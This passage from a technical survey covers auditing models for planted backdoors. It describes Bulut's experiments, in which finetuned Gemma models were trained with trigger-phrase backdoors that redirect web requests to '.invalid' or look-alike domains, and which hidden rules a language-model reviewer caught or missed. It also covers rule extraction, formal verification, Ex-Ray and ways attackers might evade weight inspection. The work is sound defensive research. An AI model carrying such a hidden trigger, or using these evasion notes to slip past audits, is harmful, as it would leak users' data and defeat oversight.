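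If the codeword does appear in the data, the rules may point to the wrong cause. Suppose it occurs in 1% of prompts, all of them about highly controversial topics, which make up 10% of the data. RuleSHAP might produce a rule that highly controversial topics lead to strange answers. This rule would cover every prompt with the codeword, but nine out of ten prompts it covers would lack the codeword. Its Matthews correlation with the trigger (1 for a perfect match) would be only 0.30. The auditor would at least know which prompts to search, but would have to read them to find the codeword.

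The same limit applies to the answers. A backdoor that makes a model recommend a certain product or insert a security flaw into code might leave the answer's length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity unchanged. It would then not appear in any rule, even if one of the ratings described its trigger perfectly.

The auditor can add properties, such as whether a prompt contains a date, a web address or a certain name. Each one makes a new kind of trigger visible, but the auditor has to think of it first. Adding a column for every word in the vocabulary would remove the need to guess, but most words would appear in very few prompts, and the regression penalises rules that match few prompts most heavily.

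Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, use a language model to suggest the properties. The model compares batches of successful and failed answers and proposes yes-or-no conditions that might separate them. For arithmetic questions, these include "first operand divisible by 3" and "result between 175 and 200". A program checks each condition against the data and keeps those that separate the two groups best. RuleSHAP then builds rules from these and a few handwritten conditions.

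The resulting rules can be quite precise. Sovrano and colleagues replaced the activations of individual neurons in the model Qwen2-7B with average values, which caused some new arithmetic errors and corrected some old ones. For 114 of the 135 influential neurons they found, the rules predicted which answers would change on new examples, with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70.

They did not look for planted triggers, and their method needs to know which answers count as failures. A program can check this for arithmetic, but in an audit someone would first have to collect suspicious answers, perhaps from complaints or an incident. If a codeword had caused those answers, a language model comparing their prompts with ordinary ones might well notice the codeword and propose it as a condition. Such a condition could never come from the fixed list of 11 ratings.

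## Language models: reading a planted rule from the weights

RuleSHAP works from prompts and answers alone, so it cannot find a codeword that none of the prompts contains. The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone types the codeword. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model can find it there. In the paper's setting, a company trusts a model and receives a finetuned version of it, which Bulut calls an update, from a supplier. The company also has a brief, a few sentences on what the update should change.

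Nobody can read millions of weights, so a script compares the old weights with the new ones and writes a one-page summary of the differences. A second language model, the reviewer, then reads the summary and judges whether the update does something harmful that the brief does not cover.

### How the script makes the page

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a vector v that sums up its current state, and gives every token w in its vocabulary the score

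score(w) = e_w · v,

where e_w is a vector that belongs to the token. Tokens with high scores are likely to come next. Bulut's script puts changes in the weights into this formula in place of v, so it can list the tokens that a change affects most without running any text through the model.

The more useful of the page's two tables concerns the last feed-forward layer, whose output goes almost directly into the scores. The company supplies six example tasks with model answers, which contain 115 different tokens. For each of these tokens a, the script feeds e_a into the layer with the old weights and with the new ones, and takes the difference:

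d_a = F_new(e_a) − F_old(e_a)

It then scores d_a against the whole vocabulary and lists the five tokens that the update raises most. On the page for one backdoored update, the row for "test" begins with "invalid", which scores 9.0 standard deviations above the average token. All the web addresses in the example tasks end in ".test", so the row suggests that the update makes the model write ".invalid" where it should write ".test".

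Harmless finetuning also changes many scores, so the company finetunes the trusted model 22 times on its own clean data to show what is normal. The page shows how many of these reference updates raise the same token's score in the same place. None of them does so for "invalid" at "test".

The other table covers every layer, but less completely. For each matrix of weight changes, the script finds the 16 directions in which the change is largest and lists the tokens that lie along them. In three updates Bulut examined, these directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical feed-forward matrix. The table also does not show whether a token became more or less likely.

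### The planted rules

Bulut finetuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. A third of the web tasks had a trigger phrase in the prompt, the name of an invented project such as "the Beech trial". In the main backdoor, the model responds to the trigger by writing code that contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address in the task. A real attacker could use such a redirect to collect a company's data.

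Of the four other harmful rules, one redirects the request to ".localhost", one redirects it to a look-alike domain, one adds a second request to a host that collects usage data, and one changes a single character of the address. Two harmless rules, one that renames a variable and one that adds a routine header to the request, test whether the reviewer can tell a dangerous hidden rule from a pointless one.

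Before any review, Bulut checked that each model had learned its rule. Each model answered 300 new prompts: 100 with the trigger, 100 with a different project name and 100 with neither. To pass, it had to follow the rule on at least 95% of the triggered prompts. In each of the other two groups, it had to answer at least 95% of the prompts correctly and follow a hidden rule on at most 2%. Of the 48 models with the main backdoor, 47 passed, but only 3 of the 16 models with the added header did. The RuleSHAP experiments show why this check matters, since at least one model in them seems to have largely ignored an instruction that the extraction method was supposed to recover.

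### What the reviewer had to answer

The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, had no tools. For each update, it received the brief, the six example tasks and the page. Under the standard brief, the update should make the model better at writing web requests and change nothing else, including where requests go. The prompt included a warning that most rows are noise and an instruction not to guess a trigger.

The reviewer could report up to three findings. For each, the reviewer had to state which rows it relied on, what text the update replaces, inserts or removes, where in the request this happens, and whether the brief allows it. The reviewer also gave a probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief does not cover. Bulut counted an update as flagged if this probability was above 50%.

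### Flagging the update

The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 updates with the main backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. Its AUROC (called AUC in the image detector trials) was 0.968, where 1 is perfect separation. The threshold was 50%, but any threshold between 21% and 59% would have given the same result, because none of these updates scored in that range. Detection got worse as poisoned examples made up less of the training data, from 15 of 16 updates flagged at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%.

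The false alarm rate was 2.2%. If one update in a hundred had this backdoor, about 28% of the reviewer's alarms would be real.

The reviewer's verdicts depended on the evidence. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the redirect, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47.

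It is less clear that the job needs a language model. Bulut wrote several scripts that read the same page. The simplest picks the largest score in the table described above. Another, the word rule, looks for a row that corresponds to part of a web address and in which the update makes a word more likely that appears in none of the example answers. It gives extra weight to rows that list the same word in several forms. The trained ranker is a statistical model fitted to the numbers in each row of earlier pages.

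| Reader of the page | Backdoored updates flagged (of 47) | Clean updates flagged (of 320) | AUROC | Backdoored updates flagged at a matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 40 | 7 | 0.968 | 40 |
| Trained ranker | 15 | 0 | 0.945 | 40 |
| Word rule | 40 | 26 | 0.929 | 36 |
| Largest score | 0 | 0 | 0.838 | 15 |

The second and third columns use thresholds that Bulut fixed in advance. For the last column, Bulut adjusted each script's threshold until it raised no more false alarms than the language model. The trained ranker then caught as many backdoors as the language model. This comparison favours the scripts, because Bulut set their thresholds using the test results. In a broader comparison that included other briefs, the language model did slightly better than the word rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

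So the script does most of the analysis when it makes the page. The language model has the practical advantages that it can read a brief in ordinary English and needs no new threshold for each model. In a small trial on a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the language model flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones, while the word rule with its old threshold flagged 17 of the clean ones.

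### Stating the rule

An auditor also wants to know what the update does. For all 40 flagged updates with the main backdoor, the reviewer correctly reported in the first finding that the update replaces the end of the address with ".invalid". A script could check this because the findings have fixed fields for the action, the place and the new text.

The reviewer flagged 6 of the 15 updates that add a second request, but described the change correctly in only one of them. An auditor who relied on its findings for the other five would have looked for the wrong thing. The reviewer also gave specific findings when it wrongly flagged clean updates, mostly that the update puts an unrelated word such as "root" or "list" into a web address.

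Even when a finding is correct, the page can show only the planted rule's output, not the condition that triggers it, because the script looks at single tokens and not at the prompts in which they occur. The auditor learns that the model sometimes writes ".invalid", but not that "the Beech trial" makes it do so.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger. It ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly finetuning changed the way the model processes each token. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. If both methods worked on the same update, an auditor could combine "Beech" and ".invalid" to recover nearly the whole rule. The two studies used different models and backdoors, so the combination is untested.

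### Rules that the page was not designed for

Bulut designed the page around the redirect to ".invalid", and it works less well for rules that differ more from that redirect. The table gives the results for updates that passed the behaviour check.

| Hidden rule | Flagged by the language model | Flagged by the word rule |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
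| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Added request | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Harmless rules | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Bulut's interpretation is that the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a place that the page covers.

Bulut asked another language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to propose rules so that they would not come from the page's designer. One harmful rule makes an error check ineffective, and another adds the address of an outside server to the request. Only 29 of the 64 updates learned their rule well enough to count. The reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 harmful ones, both with the server-address rule, and 1 of the 13 harmless ones. Bulut considers the sample too small for a conclusion, but nothing in these results suggests that the method would find an arbitrary backdoor.

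Bulut also did not test attackers who know about the method. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* warns that an attacker can control which weights a defender reads if the defender chooses them by size. Bulut chose the directions in the second table by size, so an attacker could presumably try to keep a backdoor out of it by spreading the change over many small directions.

### A cheap test that runs the model

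The same reviewer caught more backdoors, flagging 46 of the 47 backdoored updates, when Bulut gave it a page made by running the models. The trusted model and the update each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely as the trusted model did.

This works even though none of the tasks contains the trigger, because the backdoor still slightly affects the probabilities. The script rounds every probability below 0.01% up to 0.01%, so it can detect a token whose probability rises to just 0.02%. An auditor who only read the model's answers would almost never see that token.

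The gap between 46 and 40 is not statistically significant, but the gap on LoRA adapters is much larger. LoRA is a popular kind of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources because it adds small matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. Of 48 backdoored adapters, the reviewer flagged none from the weights and 41 from comparing outputs. These adapters changed only the attention layers, so the table for the last feed-forward layer was empty. An auditor who can run the model safely should therefore do so, even without any idea of the trigger.

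### Writing attention as if-then rules

Other researchers try to write down what a model's internal parts compute, including the condition that Bulut's page leaves out. NeuroLogic did this for DistilBERT with thresholds on single neurons. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses features instead. These are directions in a model's activations, found by a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, and they often respond to something recognisable, such as Canadian cities.

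Attention layers let a model combine the current token with earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues describe this with three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule needs an earlier token and a current one. If a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", "English" becomes more likely.
- An absence rule suppresses the result. If the city is Montreal, "English" does not become more likely.
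- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, responds more strongly when the word "games" occurs several times.

To find skip-gram rules for an output feature u, the method calculates two numbers from the weights. The attention score measures how strongly the current feature q attends to an earlier feature k, and the value score measures how much k then promotes u:

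attention score(q, k) = d_q · (W_Qᵀ W_K d_k)

value score(k) = u · (W_V d_k)

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two features, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the layer's weight matrices. If both scores are positive, the rule is "if k occurred earlier and q is present now, then u is active". A program can apply this rule to any text.

Friedman and colleagues measured fidelity by how well the rules predicted whether a feature was active, using precision, recall and F1. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features in GPT-2 small well, though features in later layers needed more rules and got lower scores. Absence rules were also common. For example, one feature that normally responds to the end of a web address responds more weakly if "twitter" appears earlier. A person looking only at the feature's strongest examples would probably miss this.

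These scores are higher than they would be on ordinary text, because each test used equal numbers of texts on which the feature was most active and texts on which it was inactive. Suppose a set of rules correctly identifies 90% of each group. Its precision in the test is 90%, but if the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary text, its precision there is about 8%.

Friedman and colleagues did not try the method on a planted behaviour. A phrase trigger can be written as a skip-gram rule, such as "if 'Beech' occurred earlier and the model is about to finish a web address, then '.invalid'". But they studied only features active in at least 100 of 50,000 ordinary texts, which would exclude a feature that responds only to a rare trigger. One of their two ways of ranking rules also relies on ordinary text, and would probably rank a trigger rule last. The other uses only the weights, so it would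 be the better choice for an audit. The rules predict features inside one layer, so an auditor would still have to connect those features to the model's answers.

### Descriptions that need a reader

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) used descriptions that are stricter than free text but looser than such rules. The descriptions follow a fixed grammar. For example, one pattern matches a political title followed by a last name. No program can look up every possible political title, so a language model decides whether text matches. On ordinary GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models, these descriptions were about as accurate as free text and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two free-text methods.

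Free text goes furthest from a rule. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic, the company behind this research and the Claude models, counts a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation accurately. If h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

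1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In a separate test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditors found the cause more effectively with the descriptions than without them, even when they had no access to the training data.

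However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those with other methods.

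The reconstruction score cannot replace fidelity. It measures how much of an activation the second model can recover from the description, but not whether each statement is true. Removing true statements harms the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true. Like fidelity, the score is an average over ordinary text, so it can stay high even if the descriptions never mention a rare trigger.

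A rule such as "if the prompt contains 'Beech', the code uses '.invalid'" covers every prompt, so a program can test it on a million of them, count the exceptions and show them to the auditor. A description such as "the model seems to be thinking about a special project" concerns one activation on one prompt. It does not specify which other prompts would have the same effect or what the model would then write, so there is no prediction to compare with the model's answers. Two readers could also disagree about whether it fits a new case. However, free text can express ideas that nobody has put on a list of conditions, whereas RuleSHAP is limited to its fixed ratings.

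Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that produce such descriptions by translating internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to aim for a full account of how models work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

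## Confirming a suspicious rule

Rule extraction, trigger search and weight inspection all produce claims about the network that may be wrong. High fidelity is weak evidence for any one rule, because it is an average over many inputs. To test a single rule, the auditor can change new inputs to meet its condition, remove the parts of the condition that make no difference, and then look for exceptions. If the rule holds, the auditor can then investigate whether someone planted it.

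### Imposing the condition

The inputs that satisfy a rule may share some other property that actually determines the output. To test this, the auditor should take inputs that don't satisfy the rule's condition and change only the features needed to satisfy it. The best inputs are held-out clean ones from classes other than the one the rule predicts, provided that the network classifies them correctly before the change. In a second group of such inputs, the auditor should change the same features to other values that are about as unusual. Without this control, the auditor can't tell whether the network is responding to a trigger or reacts badly to any unusual input.

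Suppose an auditor has extracted this rule from a card-fraud detector: "if the amount ends in 37 cents, the merchant code is 4112 and the currency is the euro, then genuine". The auditor collects 400 held-out fraudulent payments that the detector catches, and randomly splits them into two groups.

| Change | Payments | Switched to "genuine" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's three values | 200 | 188 | 94% |
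| Control: 52 cents, code 4131, pounds | 200 | 14 | 7% |

The difference is 87 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

0.87 ± 1.96 · √(0.94 · 0.06/200 + 0.07 · 0.93/200) = 0.87 ± 0.05.

The share of payments switched is therefore about 82 to 92 percentage points higher with the rule's values than with the control. Testing fewer payments would make this result less certain.

Reese and colleagues use a related test, which divides the difference by the variation that chance alone would produce:

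z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p and p′ are the two shares, n and n′ the group sizes, and p* the share in both groups together. They require at least five inputs in each of the four possible outcomes. In the fraud example z is 17.4, and values above 2 are already rare by chance. But an auditor who tests 1,000 harmless rules at the usual 5% level will get about 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5% by the number of rules corrects for this.

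The choice of control can matter a lot. Reese and colleagues put several kinds of patch on traffic sign images. Black patches and random noise had no effect in the background at any size. On the sign itself, black patches changed the label more often than noise did, so an auditor who used only noise as a control would have underestimated the effect of simply covering part of the sign. The changed inputs should also be possible. In a traffic record, for example, the maximum of a field cannot be lower than its minimum.

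An auditor can't impose some conditions directly. Testing the rules from RuleSHAP, for example, would require making a topic less common, so the auditor has to compare new topics that satisfy the condition with similar ones that don't. Reese and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a model that sorts satellite images into about 60 types of site. For military facilities, the model's error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from its error rate at other times (|z| = 14.3). This comparison is weaker evidence than changing the condition directly, because it assumes that the time of day is unrelated to other properties of the image, such as its location, and because they had tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest z.

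### Finding the smallest condition that works

A rule can contain conditions that have nothing to do with the trigger. To find them, the auditor repeats the test, each time making one condition false and keeping the others true. Leaving a condition unset is not enough, because many inputs may already meet it. For example, if a condition requires the currency to be euros and 60% of the payments are already in euros, leaving the currency unchanged would keep the condition true for most of them.

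| Conditions that are true | Switched to "genuine", out of 200 |
|---|---|
| All three | 188 |
| All except the currency | 187 |
| All except the merchant code | 22 |
| All except the 37 cents | 16 |

The currency makes no difference, but the other two conditions are both necessary, so the rule shortens to "if the amount ends in 37 cents and the merchant code is 4112, then genuine".

The auditor should remove one condition at a time and retest the remaining ones after each removal. Suppose that either the 37 cents or the merchant code were enough by itself. Removing either one alone would change nothing, so an auditor who dropped both at once would lose the trigger. Removing them in a different order would reveal both triggers. A single pass through 20 conditions takes 20 tests, while trying every combination would take about a million. The pass ends with a set of conditions that are all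 needed, though a different order might lead to a smaller set.

The smallest condition that works may also be smaller than the trigger the attacker planted, because the network may need only part of that trigger. For example, Neural Cleanse's reconstruction of a 16-pixel square trigger had a size of 12.

### Searching for exceptions

The 12 payments that the detector still caught show that the fraud rule does not hold for every input, and they may also show how to correct it. If all 12 are for more than 5,000, the auditor can add "and the amount is at most 5,000" to the rule and search for exceptions to the new version. If the auditor has the model's weights, this search can use gradients, repeatedly changing the free features in the direction that raises the "fraud" score.

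If the search finds no counterexample, a verifier may be able to prove that none exists. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a rule and tries either to prove the rule or to return a counterexample. Most verifiers calculate bounds on the values each neuron can take when the rule's condition is true. For example, the small intrusion detector's score never exceeds −1.5 when t = 1, and this bound proves the rule "if t = 1, then benign".

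Bounds are often too loose to confirm a rule. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but a program that bounds each neuron separately gets a range of 0 to 1 for both, and so a range of −1 to 1 for the output. It can prove that the output stays below 0.3 by splitting the range of x into quarters, because the two neurons can differ by at most 0.25 within each quarter. Modern verifiers track relations between neurons and so need fewer splits, but they still split the problem when their bounds are too loose.

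An annual competition tests verifiers on a common set of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 tasks on 553 networks, which range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Some tasks have the same form as an extracted rule. For example, some networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays within an expected range whenever certain inputs are within given ranges.

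Network size is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. The tasks for the network with 138 million parameters concern small changes to one given image, sometimes to a single pixel. A rule such as "if there is a white square in the corner, then 7" covers every possible image with that square, including meaningless noise. This rule would be far harder to prove and is probably false, even if the square makes the network answer 7 on every real digit.

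A tool can report that a rule holds without having proved it. SobolBox, one of the competing tools, can do so after an extensive search finds no exception. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". Counterexamples are easier to check because the auditor can run the network on them. In 2026 the competition's organisers began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the rule's condition exactly. They had previously allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule while another received credit for an exception slightly outside the condition.

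### What a proof can cost

Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here "no" means the rule fails, so the evidence is essentially a counterexample. For numerical inputs, Wurm uses a list of which neurons are on and which parts of the rule are true at the counterexample. Once these are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear, and a program can quickly determine whether any input satisfies them.

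"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. A method that was fast for every network and rule would therefore give a fast method for each of those problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. An auditor can refute a rule with a single input, but there may be no similarly short proof that a rule is true.

The proof uses 3SAT, a well-known hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Wurm turns any such formula into a network:

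1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One neuron is positive only if the input is above one half, which stands for "true", and another only if it is below one half, which stands for "false".
2. Each clause becomes a unit that adds up the three matching neurons and caps the total at 1. It stays at 0 if none of the clause's three parts is true.
3. If there are q clauses, the output neuron adds up their values and subtracts q − 1. The result reaches 1 only if every clause reaches 1.

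The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" fails exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Anyone who could always check such rules quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) obtains a similar hardness result for narrow networks by packing all the true-or-false values into the digits of a single input. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the difficulty remains after small random changes to the weights, so it doesn't depend on careful tuning.

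### Checking rules against each other

An auditor can also look for problems in a set of rules without running the network. Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if at least one network could satisfy them all. For the small intrusion detector, "if t = 1, then benign" and "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then malicious" are inconsistent because they give different answers when t, x1 and x2 are all 1. A method that returns both rules has made a mistake.

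A set of rules is exhaustive if it leaves at most one permitted output for every input. Wurm's simplest example has one numerical input and two rules, "if x ≤ 0, then the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, then the output is 0". Without the second rule, the network could give any output for positive x. Such gaps matter in an audit because a trigger could lie in one.

Checking if-then rules for either consistency or exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard. Wurm also proved that a finite set of such rules can be both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network's output is constant. If the output varies, one can always alter the network slightly inside some region without breaking any rule. This limit applies to numerical outputs, and a finite list of rules can still determine every label, as the complete truth table for the 16-feature XSS detector did.

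### Proofs within reach

Co-NP-completeness describes the worst case, but an auditor only has to check one rule on one network, which may be easier. The rule's condition fixes some inputs, which often determines whether many neurons are on or off. If k neurons remain undecided, there are at most 2^k linear cases to check. For ten undecided neurons, that is at most 1,024 small problems, which a laptop can solve quickly.

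A dishonest supplier could presumably make a network that is slow to verify. If the verifier runs out of time, the auditor learns nothing about the rule.

The fraud rule's trigger works 94% of the time, which is enough to show that the rule is dangerous without a proof. Proofs are more valuable for showing that a network has no trigger of a certain kind. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) combines a verifier with random sampling to do this for small patches on digit images. The method draws five images at random and tries to prove that no single patch makes the network give all five the target label. If some patch worked on at least 90% of images, it would work on all five with probability at least 0.9^5, or 59%, so the proof could succeed for at most 41% of random sets. If it succeeds for clearly more than 41%, the method rules out such a patch, with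 a small chance of error that the user sets.

For one small network, 95 random sets were enough to rule out a 3-by-3-pixel patch with target label 0, and 188 were enough for label 2. Out of six networks, the method cleared three for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Average running times ranged from half an hour to eight hours. These results do not cover larger patches or other kinds of trigger.

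Pham and Sun also planted backdoors in 45 networks, and their trigger search recovered the exact white square in all 33 where the attack had worked. But they also found triggers for two labels in a clean network, with success rates of at least 80%, so confirming a rule doesn't prove that someone planted it.

### Was the rule planted?

The TrojAI tool Ex-Ray is the classic attempt to tell injected backdoors from natural triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a natural trigger in an ordinary, downloaded image classifier. A small patch showing a junco's eyes and beak made the classifier label 78% of hummingbird images as juncos. The patch works because it contains features that really distinguish juncos from hummingbirds.

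Ex-Ray starts with a trigger that another tool has found and compares two sets of neurons in one layer. The first set, M1, separates the original class from the target class. If the program swaps the values of these neurons between images of the two classes, both labels switch. The second set, M2, does the same for images of the original class with and without the trigger. Each set is a list of numbers from 0 (leave this neuron alone) to 1 (swap it completely), and the program looks for the smallest set that works. It calls the trigger natural if

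Σ min(M1, M2) > β · min(Σ M1, Σ M2),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If this test fails, a second check tries whether each set can do the other's job.

In the small intrusion detector, swapping h1 between clean malicious and clean benign inputs switches both labels, so M1 is (1, 0). Swapping h2 between malicious inputs with and without the marker also switches both labels, so M2 is (0, 1). M1 and M2 have no hidden unit in common, so Ex-Ray would count the marker as planted.

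On one set of TrojAI models, the trigger-search tool ABS wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean models. Adding Ex-Ray cut this to 19, but ABS then caught only 198 of the 276 backdoored models, down from 254. An attacker could presumably exploit this weakness by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

Later work offers more clues about whether a trigger was planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that STRIP, which blends images together, performs poorly on natural triggers because their features get lost among the normal features of the other images. Reese and colleagues searched for small patches on traffic signs in clean and backdoored models. Excluding patches that shared an original or target label with a planted trigger, none worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers almost always worked on all of them. Larger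 patches had high success rates in both clean and backdoored models. If the gap for small patches also held for payments, the 94% in the fraud example would point towards a planted trigger, but the auditor would first have to measure success rates on clean fraud detectors.

### Triggers that are ordinary inputs

A semantic backdoor works without a patch or special value. The attacker might add photographs of an unrelated kind of object to the training data and label them all as one of the existing classes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Clean models also have to assign unfamiliar objects to one of their classes, and they often choose certain classes more than others, so an unexpected label for an unfamiliar object is very weak evidence of a backdoor.

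In one hypothetical case, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training service and knows exactly which data and training procedure the service should use. The authority itself trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones. It then measures how much the service's model differs from the clean models in its scores on a set of images, and sets the threshold for that difference that best separates its own clean and poisoned models.

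Berta and colleagues report a score equal to the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. With ordinary training and the standard test images, the method scored 0.86 on two image collections, which is two mistakes among 28 models. It scored 1 on both when the authority also asked for adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small changes in its input. Ex-Ray scored between 0 and 0.21 on the one collection where they tried it.

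The comparison needs no triggered images, but it can identify only a suspicious model, not the rule behind it. An auditor who has a suspected rule could repeat the first check on each of the clean models. If the fraud rule's values switch the decision on 94% of payments in the supplied detector and about 7% in 14 honestly trained ones, the normal training procedure is unlikely to have produced the rule.

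### What training data and records add

Training data can show where a rule came from. In the fraud example, the auditor would pull out every training payment with 37 cents and merchant code 4112. These might be thousands of honest payments for a train ticket that always costs the same amount, in which case the detector has learned a real but exploitable regularity. If many of them are known frauds labelled "genuine", poisoning is much more likely.

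The auditor can then retrain several detectors without the suspicious payments and impose the condition again. As a control, the auditor can retrain others without an equal number of other payments. If the effect disappears only when the suspicious payments are removed, those payments caused it. If no training payment satisfies the condition, the supplier may have withheld data, or someone may have edited the weights after training.

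None of this reveals anyone's intentions. Wrong labels can be accidents, and the rule "TTL ≤ 63" in the campus traffic detectors came from a network's layout. Provenance records show who supplied each batch of data, who changed it and which training run produced each version of the model. A hundred false labels that one contractor added in one afternoon are more suspicious than a hundred scattered over five years, which look like ordinary errors. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and checks on a model's provenance alongside technical tests, because no single safeguard is enough.

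### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, reply that these backdoors may still be removable. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common result, without knowing which sums the program gets wrong.

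A similar method works for a model if the true labels are close to a linear function of the features. To get a trustworthy answer for one input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates from the two answers. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. An attacker who has corrupted the model's answers around that input gains little, because the random points are usually far away from it.

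The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The true labels must also be close to a simple function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the defender usually has to assume this. The basic linear method magnifies errors. With 100 features, it guarantees an answer within 1 unit of the truth only if the model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs.

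The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, which is not true of photographs or network traffic. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.
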